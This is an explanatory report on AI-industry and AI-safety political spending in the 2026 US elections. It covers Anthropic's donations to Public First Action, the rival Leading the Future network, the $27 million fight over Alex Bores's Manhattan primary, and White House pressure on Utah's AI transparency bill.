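
Employees of competing companies also gave. Carson told CNBC that his group had donors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. The amounts in the public filings are small compared with the Anthropic employees' gifts, but larger gifts could have gone to the nonprofit.

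In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, which works for a Republican majority regardless of its candidates' views on AI. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) links his donations to the company's efforts to improve its relations with the Trump administration.

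### Could Anthropic's gifts pay for election ads?

Many reporters assumed at first that Anthropic's money could go to candidates. Bloomberg Government titled its 2026 story *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. In its February announcement, Anthropic did not say that the money would go to candidates or mention any restriction on its use. The company wrote that Public First Action would support public education, promote safeguards, and work with politicians who shared its priorities.

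Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer reported the statement in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, after asking whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The restriction avoids a conflict with that ban, which may be why Anthropic imposed it.

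In its July announcement, Anthropic wrote that the terms of both gifts rule out influencing elections, including those for state and local office. In April, the spokesperson had mentioned only the federal restriction. The first gift's terms may always have covered state and local races, or the two sides may have tightened them later. The gift agreements would settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published them. Either way, neither gift could legitimately pay for an ad telling people how to vote in a congressional race.

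The FEC filings are consistent with this but can't prove it, because they don't trace individual dollars through a nonprofit's account. Public First Action sent about $24.3 million to its own super PACs and $2 million to another group in Colorado. By its own count, it had raised more than $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June, enough to cover those transfers as long as those donors had not imposed similar terms. Citation Needed lists transfers to the super PACs totaling $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. That timing could raise suspicion, but the nonprofit could have made those transfers entirely with other donors' money.

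Anthropic's money can help with elections indirectly. If it pays for staff, polling or public education, the nonprofit can save other donations for its super PACs. This spending also raises the limit on the nonprofit's election work, because tax rules bar a 501(c)(4) from making such work its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must stay below half of the group's spending, according to Transformer, although the safe share may be much lower. Under the one-half limit, a nonprofit that spends $20 million of Anthropic's money on education can spend almost $20 million more of other people's money on elections.

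Other ads praise a politician without asking for votes. In a New Jersey ad, Public First Action said the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Tax rules don't necessarily count such an ad as political activity, but it could still help a congressman's reelection. Whether Anthropic's money may pay for it depends on how the gift agreements define influencing an election. It isn't publicly known who paid for the Gottheimer ad.

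Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the early news reports. Transformer argued that the silence helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors believed Anthropic's wealth was behind its campaigns. It also suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger". The group's later spending shows that it had found other donors willing to fund election spending. In June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, still described Anthropic as backing the super PACs that supported Bores.

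### A transparency campaign with unnamed donors

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. By April it had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million that, under the terms of Anthropic's gift to the group, could not have come from Anthropic. It refused to discuss where that money came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that no other AI nonprofit was then known to be sending money to super PACs. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with hidden donors, but its super PACs got their money from donors they named.

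Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that the arrangement was "pretty standard", which is true of American politics generally, and that the spending by Leading the Future's backers had motivated him to give. The disclosure demanded of AI developers also has a different purpose, which is to help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous. But voters have reason to want to know who is paying for a campaign about AI rules, especially when some of the possible donors work for the companies the rules would cover.

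Public First Action's support for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado, was even harder to see. The group gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that supports Latino candidates, which spent $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against his primary opponent. Neither group disclosed the transfer before the June 30 primary. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed it the next day.

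Public First Action's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the gift but said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads and that his group "did not pay for any particular expenditures". The arrangement was legal, and Latino Victory Fund had its own reasons to help Rutinel, since it had already endorsed him in October 2025. But voters couldn't learn before election day that an AI group had supplied the $2 million. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, was told about the method but not the names of the groups. She compared it to "pop-up PACs", which donors create just before an election to exploit gaps in the reporting schedule.

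### The smaller groups

Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that favors stricter AI regulation. It had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by mid-June, according to Michigan Public, and more than $976,000 on Rutinel by the end of June. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of the main donors to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and made his fortune in the industry whose election strategy Leading the Future copied. Beyond supporting tougher rules, You Can Push Back has a less developed public program than Public First.

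Guardrails Alliance supports strong AI safety regulation, workers' rights, and less influence for AI billionaires over elections. Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic organizers, launched it in June with money from tech employees, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) reported that it had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. Its FEC filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June. The $5 million may have included pledges, money already spent, or funds held elsewhere.

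Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify. It launched on March 23 as a coalition of conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and planned to spend at least $10 million during the year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the coalition called for safeguards for children, workers and the country. Its launch video included parents who had testified to Congress that AI chatbots had harmed their children.

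The coalition grew out of a Signal group of conservatives who had campaigned against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Littlejohn, one of its organizers, sums up its position in *Fighting for a Better Future* as "no preemption without protection". The coalition would let Congress override the states only to the extent that Congress passes its own protections for families, workers and communities. That is close to Public First's position, although the coalition says more about chatbots and family life than about the catastrophic misuse of frontier models.

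Its election spending, however, included support for four Republican Senate candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa and $81,000 for Roger Marshall in Kansas. The Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". A voter who saw only that ad could easily have taken the sponsor for an industry group.

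The alliance's published policies, especially on preemption and children, place it with the safety-aligned groups, but its campaign spending was more like a Republican group's. The alliance and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that also supports AI rules, want different parties to control the Senate. They were on opposite sides in Kansas, and Tomorrow Together announced $2.5 million in ads against Marshall and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

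Trackers can hide these differences. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, which lists where the industry's money went, describes Jobs and Democracy as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry" candidates. That label may fit the donors, but it is misleading about the super PAC's goals.

### Where the two main networks agree

Anthropic's February announcement listed the priorities it shared with Public First Action, and Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gives nearly the same list for the group itself. Compared with Leading the Future's statements and its conduct over the RAISE Act, the differences are smaller than the attack ads would suggest:

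| Issue | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Against overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards | For one national framework in place of differing state laws |
| Transparency | For public disclosure by frontier developers about how they manage risks | Supported the final RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports |
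| Child safety | For protections | For protections |
| Chip exports | For controls that keep advanced AI chips from rivals such as China | Against policies that help China overtake the US, a position that leaves chip sales open |

Both networks could accept a federal law that overrides state laws. Carson told CNBC that if Congress produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The networks disagree about how much protection Congress has to provide in exchange, and about whether states should keep legislating while it decides. Public First accuses Leading the Future of asking for a federal standard in public while resisting regulation in private. Andreessen Horowitz's support for the 2025 moratorium makes the charge plausible.

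Both sides of the debate over chip export controls talk about beating China. Public First supports the controls, whose advocates argue that Chinese developers will fall behind if they can't buy the best chips. Opponents argue that the controls cost American chip makers sales and push China to build its own chips.

The two sides may disagree most about which rules should follow disclosure. Public First's February list included targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. It asked for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments to slow or block a release that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Leading the Future objected to a ban on such releases in the earlier version of the RAISE Act.

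### Is Anthropic buying its own rules?

The Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's largest companies pay to influence the politicians who will regulate them, everyone else's concerns get less attention. It counts Anthropic among those companies, alongside OpenAI and its investors. Molly White told Michigan Public that the contest between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules it can easily follow but its rivals can't.

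Anthropic anticipated the charge in February, writing that good governance would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that disclosure rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller companies. Public First mainly answers that the public already wants safeguards and that the group is opposing an attempt to buy the election. This is a reason for the group to exist, but it doesn't address whether its largest known donor has a commercial interest in the outcome.

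The claim that the rules would crush small competitors is weak when applied to the laws in California and New York, because their heaviest duties apply to Google, OpenAI and Meta but not to start-ups. Anthropic had published a policy on managing catastrophic risks before either law passed, so a law requiring one adds relatively little work for Anthropic and forces competitors to publish one too. A company that sincerely believed in such policies would also want its competitors to adopt them, so the effect on competitors is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives.

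The laws are also mild, which supports a different version of the objection. Anthropic had also asked for softer terms in California's tougher 2024 bill and largely got them, as one would expect from a company that wanted light regulation. It argued at the time that the bill was too rigid.

Anthropic's July proposals are harder to explain this way, because a government able to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's. The company makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first affected. Its opposition to preemption without strong safeguards also leaves it subject to more state laws in the meantime. But large companies can afford outside evaluations more easily than small ones, and Anthropic risks little by proposing a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. The proposals would be better evidence of its intentions if it defended them when a bill was close to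 passing.

Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in the China policies it supports. Export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic. In July, Anthropic asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Stopping these attacks would protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitations. There are serious security arguments for both policies, but Anthropic would have a business reason to support them even if those arguments were wrong.

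The same test applies to Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Brockman helps run one, so both stand to gain from light rules. Such interests mean that neither side's donors are good judges of what the public needs, though they don't make either side's policy wrong.

The Campaign Legal Center's concern about whose views get heard applies even if Anthropic is sincere. The center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also lists job losses, privacy and harm to the environment among the public's worries. None of these is among the four priorities Anthropic announced with its first gift.

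## What happened when both sides spent on Alex Bores in New York?

The two networks fought each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, about 42% of what they spent on all congressional primaries that year. Bores finished four points behind Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the AI safety law that made Bores a target.

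The seat was New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers midtown Manhattan and the neighborhoods on both sides of Central Park. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. He had won his last election with about 81% of the vote, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to replace him.

Bores entered the race in October. He grew up on the Upper East Side, had represented part of it in the State Assembly since 2023, and had sponsored the RAISE Act there. He has a master's degree in computer science. From 2014 to 2019 he worked for Palantir, a data analysis company whose government customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores says he quit because he disagreed with the company's decision to renew its ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputes.

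### Why Leading the Future chose him

On November 16, 2025, Bores got a call telling him that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that the network raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. It targeted him because of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed.

The network kept attacking Bores after Hochul signed a weaker version of the bill that it supported. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported that the group had not forgiven him and described his views as extreme. By then it may have been worried about what he would propose in Congress, or wanted to frighten other politicians. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (Scola, 2026) described the tactic as beating up on Bores so badly that others would run from the idea of regulating AI.

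The choice of district fits that explanation. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the district was an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest because it is so liberal. Another Democrat would probably support AI rules too, and Lasher already did. Defeating Bores would keep a well-informed advocate out of Congress, but it probably wouldn't change how the district's member voted on an AI bill.

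Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, thought both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to expect attacks if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

### What the ads said

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, ran the attacks. In January 2026 it reported spending $326,000 on a television and online ad about Bores's work at Palantir, an awkward subject for a Democrat campaigning against ICE. Bores sent the group a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements, but the group stood by the ad, according to City & State (2026).

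The ad had little to do with the network's goals. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the attack ads left out AI safety because the network's position on it is so unpopular. This explanation comes from a supporter, but it is plausible. In an NBC News poll that March, which Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Fairshake had also attacked Katie Porter without mentioning cryptocurrency.

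The same post says that "a PAC sponsored by Palantir" was attacking Bores for having worked there, which overstates the connection. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir founder, supports Leading the Future, but his company's only known gift went to the network's Republican arm. Still, it was inconsistent for the network to accept a Palantir founder's support while attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir.

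By June, Think Big was attacking Bores over his supporters. During the first televised debate, on June 4, three of the five ads in one commercial break were about him (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Of the two ads supporting him, one presented him as a champion of the working class, and in the other a robotic voice played an AI super PAC built to destroy him.

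### How Bores used the attacks

Bores presented the money against him as a reason to vote for him. He said AI donors had pledged $10 million because they were afraid of him after he passed "the strongest AI safety law in the country". After the debate's commercial break, he told viewers he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors". He also argued, unfairly to Lasher, that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

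The attacks gave Bores something to talk about in a field with better-known candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy with a large social media following, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who is a prominent critic of Trump. Izaguirre wrote that the attacks seemed to help Bores more than they hurt him. In May, The Verge Today (2026) said the AI companies' feud had turned him from an obscure assemblyman into the face of AI safety regulation.

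It is harder to tell how much money the attacks brought him. By June 3 his campaign had raised $3.65 million, compared with $2.62 million for Lasher, $3.92 million for Schlossberg and $6.65 million for Conway. As of February, most of Bores's contributions had come from outside New York City, and only 12% from inside the district. National attention from the attacks could explain that pattern, but so could his existing reputation among people who follow AI policy. *Time* had put him on its list of influential people in AI in August 2025, before he became a candidate.

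### The safety-aligned money arrives

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, entered the race with $450,000 for Bores after Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported this on February 19, a week after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action.

Spending for Bores was small at first. By early March the network had spent $602,208 supporting him, against $1.95 million in attacks, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Transformer (2026) lists another $260,000 or so from Jobs and Democracy in the first week of April. By June 6, *The New York Times* put the total from four super PACs supporting Bores or attacking his opponents at $6.5 million. When the polls closed, the total for Bores was about $19 million. If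 the last two totals cover the same groups, roughly two-thirds of the money came in the final two and a half weeks.

Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire behind You Can Push Back, pledged about $3.5 million. He told the AP that he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Leading the Future made the threats, not OpenAI itself. Newsday also describes Larsen as an investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest as well as a view on regulation.

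These are the amounts that the main groups spent on the race:

| Group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future network) | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First network) | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million, depending on the count |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | Nearly $2 million by mid-June, with $3.5 million pledged |
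| Other groups in the $19.26 million total | For Bores | Roughly $1 million to $4 million, by subtraction |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts spending on the attacks at $8.15 million, based on federal filings, and other reports round this to $8 million. After losing, Bores said his opponents had spent more than $10 million. Leading the Future had pledged $10 million, but its reported spending fell almost $2 million short.

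The totals for his supporters differ mainly because they include different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the Public First network's share at roughly $13 million. Subtracting $8.15 million from Sledge's $21.3 million figure for both networks gives about the same amount, $13.15 million. Transformer's tracker, however, attributes about four-fifths of Jobs and Democracy's $18.49 million, or nearly $15 million, to Bores. The tracker may include ads against his rivals that Sledge left out, but the published totals don't show whether it does.

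AInauten's larger figure of $19.26 million also includes groups outside the two networks. On primary day, The Verge Today (2026) gave a similar total of $19.4 million for two super PACs connected to Anthropic and the one connected to Larsen. The second Anthropic-connected group was probably DREAM NYC, whose only disclosed donor was an Anthropic employee who gave $50,000. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites Politico's lower tally of around $18 million. Adding $19.26 million to the $8.15 million in attacks gives the $27.4 million that appeared in many headlines.

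Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears as a donor to the super PACs that ran the ads, though those headlines often described the race as a fight between the two companies. Vlasto ignored this when he told the AP that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Bores's supporters also ignored it when they blamed OpenAI for the attacks.

### Lasher's advantages

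Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had once worked for Nadler. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also supported him. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the Upper East Side in Congress, and of several large unions, including the city's teachers' union.

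The two assemblymen agreed on almost everything. When *The New Yorker* asked Bores to name a policy he and Lasher disagreed on, he couldn't. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centers. Brad Carson, who leads Jobs and Democracy, told the AP before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

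With so little policy to argue about, Bores's rivals attacked him over the money that was supposed to protect him. At the June 4 debate, Lasher said that Bores was telling voters only half the story, because he talked about the AI company spending millions to defeat him but not about Anthropic or the crypto billionaire trying to elect him. Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

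Groups supporting Bores spent about $19.3 million, nearly the same as the total of about $18.2 million that Bloomberg's super PAC and Think Big spent on helping Lasher or hurting Bores. Think Big did not campaign for Lasher. The usual account, that Bores lost although his supporters outspent the other side by more than two to one, leaves out Bloomberg's $10 million.

### The result

In the certified count, Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9%) and Bores won 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg got 10.9%, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7.2%, and Conway 6.1%. The slightly higher figures in early reports, such as 39.04% and 35.01% in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026), came from an unofficial count on primary night, when about 94% of the scanners had reported.

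Only 107,890 people voted. The AI groups and Bloomberg's super PAC had spent about $37.4 million, or almost $350 for each vote.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children. Rogelberg adds that Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. Lasher won the general election in November.

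### What the polls can show

Seven firms published ten polls of the primary between February and May. Schoen Cooperman Research, Public Policy Polling, GQR, Hart Research, Honan Strategy Group and Tavern Research are Democratic pollsters, and Emerson College is not. Transformer identified who paid for three of the polls taken around the end of February, and the table names those clients.

| Dates | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
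|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Feb. 25–Mar. 2 | GQR, for Conway's campaign | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Mar. 9–13 | Hart | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
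| Apr. 16–22 | Honan | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | Not separate |
| May 11–15 | Tavern | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| June 23 | Certified result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

The late February polls are a good reason not to trust either network's account of its own success. Leading the Future's pollster had Bores at 11%, and Public First Action's had him at 20% a few days later. With samples of 300 and 608 voters, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two firms probably used different methods. Carson said at the time that nearly $2 million in attacks had left Bores "leading the primary". Bores led by one point in a poll commissioned by Carson's own organization, and that poll can't show what caused the lead.

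Comparing polls by the same firm avoids some of these problems. In GQR's polls, Bores rose from 11% to 26% between the end of February and mid-May. The attacks didn't stop him from gaining support, although he might have gained more without them. But Lasher also rose in GQR's polls, from 11% to 23%, without the publicity of being attacked by an AI super PAC. In Hart's polls, Lasher gained six points between March and May, and Bores gained only two. Much of the movement seems to have come from former Schlossberg supporters and undecided voters choosing between the two assemblymen.

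The timing of the polls weakens the popular theory that Leading the Future made Bores a serious contender by targeting him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was in single digits before the network got involved. He credited the backlash with lifting Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". But the earliest of the ten polls, taken almost three months after the network declared Bores its target, still had him at 9%. If there was a backlash, it was slow to show up in the polls, and by then Jobs and Democracy was also advertising for him.

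A more modest version of Calvin's argument is more plausible. The attacks brought Bores national coverage, gave him a simple message, and persuaded Larsen and others to spend on him. All of this helps a little-known candidate, though nobody can say how many votes it won him.

### Did the safety-aligned money help?

The Emerson poll is the best starting point for judging the effect of the late spending, because an independent pollster conducted it about five weeks before the vote. It had Bores at 20% and Lasher at 22%, which gave Bores about 48% of their combined support. Between the poll and the June 23 vote, Bores's supporters spent most of their $19 million, and about a third of the voters made up their minds. Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17, which left Bores with about 47% of their combined vote.

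If the late spending had helped Bores a lot, voters should have moved toward him and away from Lasher, and there is no sign that they did. But the poll's margin of error was nearly five points, which could hide a small benefit, and Bloomberg's $10 million may also have canceled one out. The Public First network's ads may therefore have had some effect, even though Bores lost.

The same comparison counts against the idea that his supporters' money lost him the election. If the attacks on his supporters had done serious damage, his share against Lasher should have fallen noticeably after mid-May, but it hardly changed. His rivals clearly thought the money made him vulnerable, since they spent so much of the debates on it. The Verge Today asked whether any corporate money, even from the "good guys" of AI, might be a liability, and some voters may well have decided that it was. Moore (2026),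 in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether all the attention had brought Bores closer to victory or further from it.

### Did the industry win?

NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Bores lost by only 4,303 votes, so he would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters (2% of everyone who voted) had chosen him instead. The $8 million in attack ads could have changed that many votes, but so could Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money.

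The network gained little in policy, because Bores lost to another supporter of the RAISE Act. The two won almost three-quarters of the vote. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this limited response as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss. The network may also have seen no advantage in celebrating a win by someone who disagreed with it, or in reminding voters of an unpopular campaign.

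Some of the evidence for local causes predates most of the spending. In early March, when the two networks had spent only $2.55 million, prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, according to Transformer. Nadler had just endorsed him. The Upper West Side had also decided the seat in 2022, when redistricting put Nadler and Maloney in the same district and Nadler won. City & State described the 2026 result as the West Side keeping the seat.

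Neighborhood loyalty doesn't fully explain the results. Lasher won his own side of the park comfortably, but he also took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in areas with younger voters, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. The endorsements from Hochul and Bloomberg and the ads from Bloomberg and Think Big may each have persuaded some of Bores's neighbors to prefer Lasher, but precinct results can't separate their effects.

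Local advantages are therefore the best-supported explanation for why Lasher was the favorite, but the cause of his final four-point lead is still unclear. By the end, not everyone considered him the favorite. Annie McDonough of City & State argued during the campaign that the joint attacks on Bores's supporters were a sign that Bores was ahead, and Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (2026) described the latest polls as head-to-head.

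The race was also a poor test of whether voters care about AI, because a voter who wanted strict AI rules could choose either of the leading candidates. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) had presented it as a test the day before the primary. Rogelberg cites research by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other.

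The loss mattered more to Public First than Carson had suggested when he said that his side would win either way. The Information reported that he afterward called it a "tactical defeat". Lasher's views on AI made the loss less damaging for policy. But Carson had promised that no official who supported AI safeguards would stand alone, and Public First's network had spent at least $13 million on Bores, the best-known of them, and he still lost.

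## Did the money punish or deter other state lawmakers?

There is little sign that the money punished or deterred other state lawmakers in 2026. Bores is the only sponsor of a frontier AI safety bill known to have faced a multimillion-dollar attack from an AI super PAC. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress with help from the safety-aligned side. Doug Fiefia, who proposed a similar law in Utah, beat a sitting state senator. Fiefia's bill failed, but the documented pressure against it came from the White House. It is too early to be sure, because most legislatures finished their 2026 sessions before Bores lost on June 23.

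### How an attack on one lawmaker could change what others do

Deterrence works more on the people watching an attack than on its target. Donors spend enough against a lawmaker known for a bill that colleagues in other states hear about it. Those colleagues must understand that the bill was the reason. They must also believe that sponsoring a similar bill could bring them the same treatment, and that this risk outweighs what they hoped to gain. Some may then drop their bills, weaken them, or leave the subject to others.

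An attack's effect on other legislators therefore depends on more than whether the target loses. If Bores had won, a legislator in a weaker position might still have doubted that she could survive $8 million in hostile ads. Even though he lost, the attacks may not deter legislators who blame his loss on Nadler's endorsement of Lasher, notice that the attacks made him famous, or expect a rival network to pay for their defense.

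Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores. Suppose 50 state lawmakers are considering frontier safety bills and the campaign persuades five of them to give up. The group would then have spent about $1.6 million for each bill it prevented, regardless of the election result in Manhattan. If none of them give up, the money only replaced one supporter of the RAISE Act with another.

The threat also depends on how many such campaigns the network could afford. Its claimed $140 million would pay for about 17 campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The $75.85 million in its federal filings would pay for nine, and the $34 million it still had shortly before the general election would pay for four.

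State legislative races are much cheaper than Bores's primary, where the attacks on him cost about $75 per vote cast. At that rate, a campaign in a state primary with 15,000 voters would cost about $1.1 million, and $140 million would pay for more than 120 such campaigns. Many state legislative races never attract $1 million, so a damaging attack could cost far less. Only a small fraction of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators will ever lead a frontier AI bill, so a network with $140 million could plausibly threaten most of those who do.

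In an early ad against Bores, Leading the Future warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). But the network didn't target Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. A legislator could conclude that it is safe to vote for such a bill and dangerous only to lead the effort to pass it. That could still hinder these bills, since each one needs someone to lead it.

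Molly White told WYSU that whichever side won the primary would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state lawmakers, Newsday reported. After losing, he said that the donors had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back". Each statement suited him at the time, so neither is strong evidence of what lawmakers in other states thought.

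Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that the money spent on Bores's side undermined the plan to intimidate other lawmakers. He described Leading the Future as "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race. His group needs legislators to believe that sponsoring a safety law won't end their careers, but his reasoning is sound within limits, because a lawmaker who expects help has less to fear from an attack.

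But that help cost $13 million or more for each defense. The money Public First Action said it had raised from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June would have paid for four or five defenses at that price. The group couldn't protect dozens of state legislators this way, although defenses in smaller races would cost less.

### The White House and Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah

Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act (HB 286). Axios' *Scoop* (February 15, 2026) reported that the bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. News From The States reported that supporters called it "the bare minimum" and stressed that it would not tell companies how to build their systems. If it had passed, Utah, a Republican state, would have joined California and New York in requiring safety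 plans from frontier developers.

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo about HB 286 to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) has a one-sentence message, which says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable" and contrary to the president's AI agenda. The office didn't name a provision it disliked or suggest an amendment. Nor did it threaten a lawsuit or a loss of federal funds, though Trump's December order had already raised both possibilities.

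Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected a week later, saying at a summit in Washington that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). On March 3, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The legislators also cited the December order's narrow exemptions.

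HB 286 still did not pass. During the floor debate, Fiefia told the story of a teenager who had died after using a chatbot. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, a procedure that sets a bill aside without defeating it, and the House never took a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Members so did not have to go on record for or against it. By March 6, Melissa McKay, a supporter, was calling the bill "unfortunately dead" in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Advocates put up billboards attacking David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

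White House pressure most likely stopped the bill, given the timing and the memo. House leaders may also have had their own doubts, and without a vote it's hard to tell how many members would have supported the bill. There is no comparable evidence that super PAC money stopped it.

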